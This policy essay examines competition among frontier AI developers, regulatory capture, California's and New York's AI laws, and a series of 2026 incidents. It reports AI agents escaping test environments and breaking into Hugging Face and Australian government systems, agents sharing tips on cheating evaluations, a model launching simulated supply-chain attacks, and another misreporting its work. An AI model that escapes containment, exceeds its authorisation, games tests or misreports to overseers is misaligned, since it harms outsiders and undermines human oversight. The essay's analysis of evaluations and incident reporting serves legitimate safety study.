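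Fixed costs add to the pressure. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whether or not it has a new model to sell. Yeni Şafak calculated that this equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. At the pace of the third quarter, when revenue rose to $16.8 billion, it equals about six years. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported another warning from the filing, that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

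Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about pressure to release isn't evidence that anyone skipped a test. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a late release. Ordinary shareholders also couldn't force a faster schedule, or a more cautious one, because a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on normal matters.

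Anthropic's behaviour in the autumn was mixed. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the pace of improvement. Ten days later the company released a new model, Opus 5.5. It explained that the call applied only to future models able to automate AI research completely, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. That distinction is defensible, but it also meant that the call required no sacrifice from Anthropic that month. Companies can still resist strong commercial pressure. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported, and OpenAI held back a release in September.

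### Who has the market power?

The evidence for the claim about size is weaker and depends on the market. The market for models looks competitive. Prices for processing text with AI fell 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led for long, according to Yeni Şafak. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months. These downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a developer platform, in August 2026. Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending there, so customers evidently pay much more for the best model. But a company in this position can't ignore its customers the way an entrenched monopolist can.

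In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, reported on three partnerships between AI developers and suppliers of computing power: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The investors had received various rights to share in revenue, be consulted on decisions and see confidential information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

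Anthropic's dependence has since increased greatly. It has agreed to pay $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic will also pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, part of the group that makes the rival chatbot Grok. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Anthropic warned that the big cloud providers could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

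A supplier with this much leverage could in principle make a developer more careful, for example by refusing to host a model that had failed its tests. In 2023 Microsoft's leverage had the opposite effect, when its job offers helped defeat OpenAI's board. Cloud companies that own shares in a developer gain when its valuation rises, and they bear little of the harm to outsiders. Premise 4 therefore holds up best in a revised form: competition gives developers a reason to hurry, and the few much larger companies they depend on have influence over them but little reason to use it for caution.

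### Safety rules that loosen when a rival goes ahead

The companies' own safety frameworks also address competition. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

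Anthropic's policy once said that the company would pause training if a model crossed certain thresholds before safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic changed key safety objectives from firm commitments to public goals and made some decisions about delay depend more on what competitors do. This account comes from *Longitudinal review* on Anthropic Lies, an anonymous and plainly hostile site that nevertheless concedes the change doesn't prove bad faith. The July 2026 version of the policy keeps the appendix on competitors. The main internal check is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give approval when a risk report relies on marginal risk.

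Such a clause is much easier to defend when a rival's release has already created the same danger than when each release adds its own. If a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's chatbot, withholding a similar model may protect few people. In the worked example, however, B's rush does not reduce the chance that A's model causes its own accident, and A's extra testing is worth 80 to outsiders whether or not B rushes. Likewise, a rival's release does not reduce the danger from a model that might escape its developer's control.

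These clauses also have a strategic argument in their favor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a future race can persuade both firms to hold back now, so a promise to be careful as long as the rival is may work better than unconditional restraint. However, once one company lapses, the clauses let the others lower their standards too. OpenAI's condition that it remain safer than the rival would slow this decline, but a company that promises only to be somewhat safer than its least careful competitor lets that competitor set its standard. A legal minimum would limit how far all of their standards could fall.

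### The objection of regulatory capture

If the state sets a minimum safety standard, large companies may shape it to suit themselves. Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed, because a company must write a framework, report incidents, pay an auditor and employ people who can deal with officials whether it has fifty customers or fifty million. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in revenue, but only about 0.03% of the revenue of a company with $30 billion. By supporting the law, the large company can look responsible and also drive out a smaller competitor.

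Crews (2026) argues in *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, that regulation would burden smaller innovators disproportionately, that partnerships between government and industry would elevate a handful of dominant firms, and that the resulting rules would be very hard to undo. Crews adds that dominant companies can profit from public alarm about AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* contrasts OpenAI's talk of broad participation with its lobbying, and suggests that the audits OpenAI recommends would form a "regulatory moat" only rich companies could cross.

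Companies can capture a regulator even when nothing shields them from competition. Regulators need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies. Officials may borrow the companies' staff, adopt their tests and gradually come to share their view of the risks. A captured regulator could be worse than none, because it would drive out rivals while officially approving the survivors' practices. In the worked example, the surviving monopolist still releases too early unless the rule actually forces it to test.

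Both Crews and Tech Policy Press were attacking a paper that OpenAI published in April 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, is a more specific proposal and so a better test of the charge. It appeared a day after a White House executive order on frontier AI and in the week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026), in a commentary also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out. OpenAI asked Congress for the following:

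- Companies would publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and large frontier developers would pay for an independent audit every year.
- CAISI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release.
- CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty.
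- Federal law would override state laws aimed at the same frontier risks.

Parts of this framework fit the theory of regulatory capture. OpenAI wants AI researchers to serve temporary tours at CAISI, and wants developers to help CAISI work out how to measure AI-driven AI research. But there is little sign that the framework would shield OpenAI from competitors. The evaluations would apply only to the most capable systems and the annual audits only to large developers, and OpenAI says the framework should not lock "today's industry structure into law". OpenAI would gain a single national rulebook, built on state laws it already supports, and no official could stop its releases. The more plausible complaint is that the rules would be too weak to restrain OpenAI. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics of the April paper had already made that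 complaint, calling the paper cover for "regulatory nihilism".

The usual reply to the moat objection is to exempt small companies. California's 2025 law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar approach based on banking, where regulators hold the largest banks to stricter standards because their failure would hurt everyone. Requirements would grow with a model's capability and a company's footprint, and small and open-source projects would avoid heavy compliance.

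Revenue thresholds solve most of the cost problem but leave a gap in safety. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue could build a very dangerous model and stay below the threshold. A capability threshold would close that gap, but somebody has to measure capability, and regulators depend on the companies most for that expertise. A sensible law might use both thresholds, imposing basic duties on anyone who builds a frontier model and more expensive ones on companies that can afford them.

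### Telling capture from sincere support

A rule can be good even if companies profit from it. In the worked example, both companies gain 8 from a law that makes them both test, and outsiders gain 160. Purely selfish companies would rightly lobby for that law. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, likewise treat industry participation as an important part of policymaking. They call it capture when companies shape the rules for private benefit at the public's expense.

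Motives are hard to observe, but lobbying records and conduct are easier. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- Where the company wants the threshold. A company seeking a moat would push to bring small rivals under the expensive duties. A company that wants mainly to bind its equals would leave them out.
- Whether it accepts rules that could cost it a launch. Publishing a document is cheap for a large developer, while a power to delay its most profitable model is not.
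- What its lobbyists ask for in private. If they work to weaken the same audits that the company praises in public, the praise means little.
- What happens to new companies after the law takes effect. If entry falls among firms that build modest models, the burden is landing in the wrong place.

Judging by the June paper alone, OpenAI does well on the threshold and badly on accepting rules that could block a launch. Its refusal to give CAISI a veto may be in good faith, since a new agency could easily make poor or slow decisions, but a company in a race has an obvious reason to prefer evaluations it can overrule. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, argued that racing leads developers to lobby harder, either for deregulation or for standards they set themselves.

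## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the releases companies held back

Until the summer of 2026, the evidence for Premise 1, that releasing a frontier model can seriously harm people who had no say in it, was mostly forecasts. Then AI agents at several companies broke into outsiders' computer systems. The damage was limited, and most of it came from models in training or testing, so these incidents support a slightly different premise, that a model can harm outsiders before it is released. In the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models even though doing so put them at some disadvantage, which is the best evidence so far for leaving release decisions to the companies.

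### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, and it ran them in a test environment with no direct internet access. On 8 July the agents found a way out of that environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test, according to OpenAI (2026).

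The agents obtained credentials, read some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials but found no sign of tampering with the models its users download, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the break-in. The company stopped it, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day, a week after the intrusion ended. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

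A technical report by OpenAI describes earlier warnings that the company missed. On 27 June an alert led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness that had allowed this and restarted the tests on 7 July, but within days the agents had found another weakness.

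The company concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. On-call staff made the first decision to carry on, rather than the board committee that can halt a release. Even after the July alert, the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how much the agents were communicating with each other. This fits Rosenbacke and colleagues' point that many decisions come before a release.

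Strict safeguards also caused a problem for Hugging Face. The company wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Rules that push companies to restrict their models further could make this problem worse for defenders.

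### Australian government sites and other cases

The Australian breach happened earlier but came to light later. According to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, on 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around repeated access blocks on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI later said that its models had accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's internal investigation found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

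OpenAI learned of the breach in August. It told the Australian government in September by emailing a public mailbox, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman a week before that formal notice. The government was also slow. Services Australia, which runs the portal, took four days to investigate the breach and report it to the national cyber security agency, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

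Fortune (2026) reported that, in another case, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board to swap tips on cheating in their tests. OpenAI discussed this publicly only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had found out. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company admitted that it needed to disclose more and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

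In late July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its cybersecurity tests. A mistake in the settings had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The Korea Times reported that Google and Meta models also got into other companies' systems during tests. The news site The Information made the Meta case public in early August.

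A similar incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines frontier models for the British government. AISI had deliberately given its test agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The agents, which ran on models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute published its findings in August and has since changed its security.

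To find out how dangerous a model is, testers remove its safeguards and ask it to do dangerous things. A law that requires more tests, whether by companies or the state, will create more of these situations unless it also sets a standard for containing them.

The Hugging Face breach is also a problem for proposals to rely on a veto over releases, since OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that was mainly responsible. The law on unreleased models has gaps, including in the European Union. Premise 1 therefore needs to cover decisions about how to train and test a model as well as the decision to release it. Those earlier decisions create the same externality, since Hugging Face had no more say in OpenAI's testing than it would have had in a release.

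### AISI's simulated attacks

A tendency that appears in tests could also remain in the product. After its own incident, AISI built a simulation to measure how often OpenAI's models would attack outsiders. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

The researchers used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In each, the tested model is partway through a hard hacking exercise, all its earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left the internet connected by accident. Another AI model simulated the outside world, including websites and the people who maintain free software, so the tests could not harm anyone. The researchers ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. They were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious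 code in software that other people's systems rely on.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security, though the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was stuck on an early step, such as creating a fake identity, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

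Clearer instructions helped a lot. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early tests, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49 (8%), which is still a lot for attacks on strangers that the instructions rule out. Astra also asked for permission in 82% of the runs in these ten scenarios. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

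The main weakness of the test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which may have made it bolder. Its suspicions weren't always sound. In one run it decided that a string was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but Astra had miscounted. Souly and colleagues think such reasoning may sometimes have been a justification for the attack rather than its cause. But Astra voiced these suspicions more often than the older models did, so they could explain part of the increase from 6.3% to 29.2%.

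The figures therefore don't measure how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, where OpenAI's safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. They are stronger evidence that newer models don't automatically behave better. But OpenAI reported in its safety overview that, in its own tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, because AISI tested for one specific kind of behaviour that had already caused trouble.

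AISI tested the model before its release on 3 September, and some early results appeared in the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. The improved version of the test did not come out until 28 September. AISI could inform OpenAI's decision but had no power to delay the release.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI had already slowed Astra down once. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and would expand its tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it paused some of its work on models. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

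OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly and began releasing it 27 days after the first announcement. It was the first model the company had rated critical for cybersecurity. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, but only a small group of trusted testers still had access to its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

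OpenAI took two bigger steps in late September:

- On 25 September it announced that it had paused training of its most powerful models. One of them had found a flaw in its network settings during a test and used it to get answers from an outside chatbot. The pause also covered evaluations and other work in which these models used tools, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI said it would resume only after improving its safeguards, including by making its test security strong enough to contain the models and monitoring them live, Mother Jones reported.
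- On 28 September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

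GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra in other ways. It wrote better and was less likely to stop before a job was done, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said the persistence that helps a model finish a hard task can also lead it to exceed its limits. OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6.

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the company's next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported it as a delay to a release. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse.

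The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. This matters because many of the year's incidents happened inside companies. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and it has given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei said the six weeks could become longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

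Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The delay doesn't bind Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues during it. The estimate is a reasonable measure of how much one company can slow the field, but it leaves out the delay's value for security work, which is what Anthropic wants the time for and which gets the full six weeks.

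### Does this mean self-restraint works?

OpenAI gave up the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was better at many tasks, while it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. This is some evidence against the claim that commercial pressure always makes companies rush releases. In the worked example of two competing companies, each always does better by rushing, but OpenAI's decision suggests that real companies also weigh other things, such as their reputation, the risk of lawsuits and their staff's concern about safety.

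But OpenAI cancelled it because the model misreported its work and exceeded its instructions, which are faults that bother paying customers. The theory of externalities predicts that companies will take most care over this kind of fault. The fault AISI found in GPT-6 Astra, a readiness to attack strangers, mainly harms outsiders, and OpenAI released that model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI could rely on its cyber safeguards to block such attacks, and a filter that makes a dishonest model honest would be much harder to build. Still, the cancellation doesn't show that OpenAI would be equally strict about dangers that don't affect its customers.

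It is also unclear how much of this restraint was voluntary. OpenAI announced its training pause in the same week that Australia's prime minister revealed the Medicare breach. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models, when a US Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. The faults may well have been reason enough, but the company was also under unusually heavy outside pressure, which may fade.

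OpenAI also set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, ran the tests and will judge when it is safe to resume training. In August OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic declined to, and no outsider could have overruled either company. Amodei similarly writes in his essay that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He favours a law that would let CAISI decide when a pause in training is warranted, but for now the US government relies on a voluntary accord.

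The autumn's decisions weaken premise 3, that a company's internal checks are unstable, because the checks worked in at least one costly case. But they worked because the people in charge wanted them to, and the public cannot ensure that they will want the same next time, so a floor is still needed.

### Florida asks a court to step in

On 3 August the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), including Florida's James Uthmeier, wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face breach. On 28 September Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and third-party approval. He also wants the court to keep ChatGPT away from minors in Florida and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting how safe it is, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*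 (2026).

Uthmeier cites statements by Altman and other AI company leaders that AI was advancing so fast that countries needed to cooperate on safety. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," he argues in the motion, and he offers to do so. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models. It said it was willing to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

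The request reaches further back than a release veto would, because it covers development, the stage at which the agents escaped, but its legal basis looks less secure. It is part of a lawsuit that Uthmeier filed on 1 June, before the breach, over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to its users, especially children. The suit relies on consumer-protection claims, which a federal judge sent back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier has to persuade a judge that laws against deceiving customers justify stopping work on models that no customer has used. The judge would also have to decide who counts as an independent third party and what they should check before approving a model. If Uthmeier won everything he asked for, the ruling would still bind only OpenAI.

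The request was still pending in late October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described it without reporting any ruling.

### Australia plans a regulator

Australia chose to write new rules for the whole industry. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a rapid review in September, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering both cyber incidents and other model misbehaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders can't check how well the measures fit what went wrong.

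Albanese also promised a new AI safety regulator. It would oversee safety measures both while companies develop models and after they deploy them, run its own evaluations and impose large fines. The government is considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches, including an offence of failing to prevent harm. Companies that report incidents promptly would probably get some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because a company that expects punishment for every incident it reports has a reason not to look hard for them.

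The length of the reporting period and, more importantly, when it starts are still undecided. OpenAI did not know about the June breach until August. If the period starts when a company discovers an incident, even a same-day report would have reached Canberra at least six weeks after the break-in. A deadline would have removed the delay between August and September, but only better monitoring by OpenAI or the agency itself could have removed the delay before OpenAI discovered the breach.

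OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report, according to ČT24. The government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027. Albanese has called the Medicare breach minor, and OpenAI will probably face no penalty for it.

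## California and New York: from banning unsafe releases to requiring published safety frameworks

California already had a law on frontier models when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but state officials decided it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. In 2024, the governor had vetoed a much stricter bill that would have banned the release of a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 but dropped it in negotiations with the governor. In both states, lawmakers settled for requiring companies to publish a safety framework and follow it.

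### SB 1047 and its ban

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations (basic arithmetic steps) and cost more than $100 million. It also covered any version of such a model that a developer made by spending more than $10 million on further training.

The central rule barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes a model committed on its own, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

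The bill had several supporting duties:

- Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, a requirement that became known as the "kill switch".
- Before releasing it, the developer had to assess the risks and file a statement that it had complied.
- From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year.

Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided whether a release's risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have sued if that judgment looked wrong. No official would have approved releases in advance, so the bill was a ban to be enforced through the courts rather than approval regulation. An earlier, tougher version would have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and made false statements punishable as perjury, but Wiener dropped both provisions in August 2024 after advice from the industry.

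The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### Is size a good measure of danger?

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

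He was right that size is a crude measure. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below 10^26. The cost threshold also covers fewer models as computing prices fall. If prices halve, a training run that uses slightly more than 10^26 operations and used to cost slightly more than $100 million would cost about $50 million. The bill would no longer cover it, though the model would be just as dangerous. Only runs of about 2 × 10^26 operations or more would then meet the cost threshold.

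But SB 1047 used size only to decide which developers had to assess their models. Whether they could release a model depended on its risk, so the developer of a huge but harmless model would have faced paperwork and an audit but could still have released it. Size is also a practical criterion because a company can usually work it out before training begins. Dangerous abilities show up only in tests, and such a law is partly meant to ensure that somebody runs those tests. Supporters also said that the state could raise the threshold if it covered too many models.

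If the bill missed small dangerous models, the obvious remedy was to add them, but the veto left the large ones uncovered too. The point about high-risk settings is also weak for the harms this bill addressed. The prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was in a test environment, and no customer was using it.

Critics had a better argument about the legal standard. The bill required "reasonable care", and a developer could not know beforehand what a court would accept as reasonable for a technology this new. Supporters replied that the standard did not demand certainty and that existing law already held developers to it. Both points seem fair. Courts regularly apply vague standards to new products, but a company has to decide whether to release its product before a court rules.

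A year after the veto, Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. A crude threshold is easier to accept when a company wrongly covered by it has to publish a report rather than hold back a product. But neither the vetoed bill nor the new law would cover the small, dangerous models he had warned about.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of AI experts for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, which cites the report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

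The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

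Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

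A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous abilities, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, its use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

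Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, no later than the day it releases the model. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outsiders took part in them. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

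Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal deployment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public has no right to see these summaries.

Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

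- someone's unauthorised access to the model's weights leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

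SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or deal with these incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a serious danger or a violation. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and normally brief their directors on the reports every quarter. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. This is a notable gap because many relevant decisions come early in development.

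A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a materially false statement about its risks. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so.

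### One model from training to release

A hypothetical company with $3 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Heron. In its safety framework, the company promises not to release a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon until two outside laboratories have tested the safeguards.

| What happens | What SB 53 requires | Can the state stop it under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| The company starts training Heron with more than 10^26 operations | A published framework that covers its frontier models | No. The company needs no permission |
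| Tests show that Heron could help a beginner make a biological weapon | The company must follow its framework | No. It doesn't have to report the result at this point |
| The company drops the promise about two laboratories | It publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days | No. The state cannot reject the change |
| Staff start using Heron in their own work | A confidential summary of the risks from internal use | No. The emergency office reads it but cannot order a change |
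| Heron disables a monitor and hides this from staff | A report within 15 days, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No. The duty is only to report |
| The company releases Heron | A transparency report by the day of release | No. There is no waiting period |
| A criminal uses Heron to help make a weapon, and 60 people die | An incident report | No. SB 53 contains no recall power |

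The company clearly breaks the law if it releases Heron without the two laboratory tests while its promise still stands, and it risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. If it removes the promise first, it has probably complied. The 30-day period seems to allow the company to release Heron before publishing the new framework, although the transparency report would have to summarise the steps it had taken under that framework.

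The state would need another law to stop Heron. SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws intact, and California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two of those laws. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. The state is also asking for an injunction, which a judge could in principle use to hold back a release. But the state would have to learn about the danger in time and then persuade the judge that the release would be unlawful. SB 53 might help the state learn about the danger, through a whistleblower or an incident report.

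### How New York lost its ban

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. The version the legislature passed in June prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for its models. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

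Technology companies lobbied against the bill while it waited for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Hochul first proposed rewriting almost all of it to resemble SB 53. Legislators resisted, and on 19 December 2025 Hochul signed the original bill on the understanding that they would amend it in the new year. The agreed amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and defined large developers by California's measure of $500 million in revenue.

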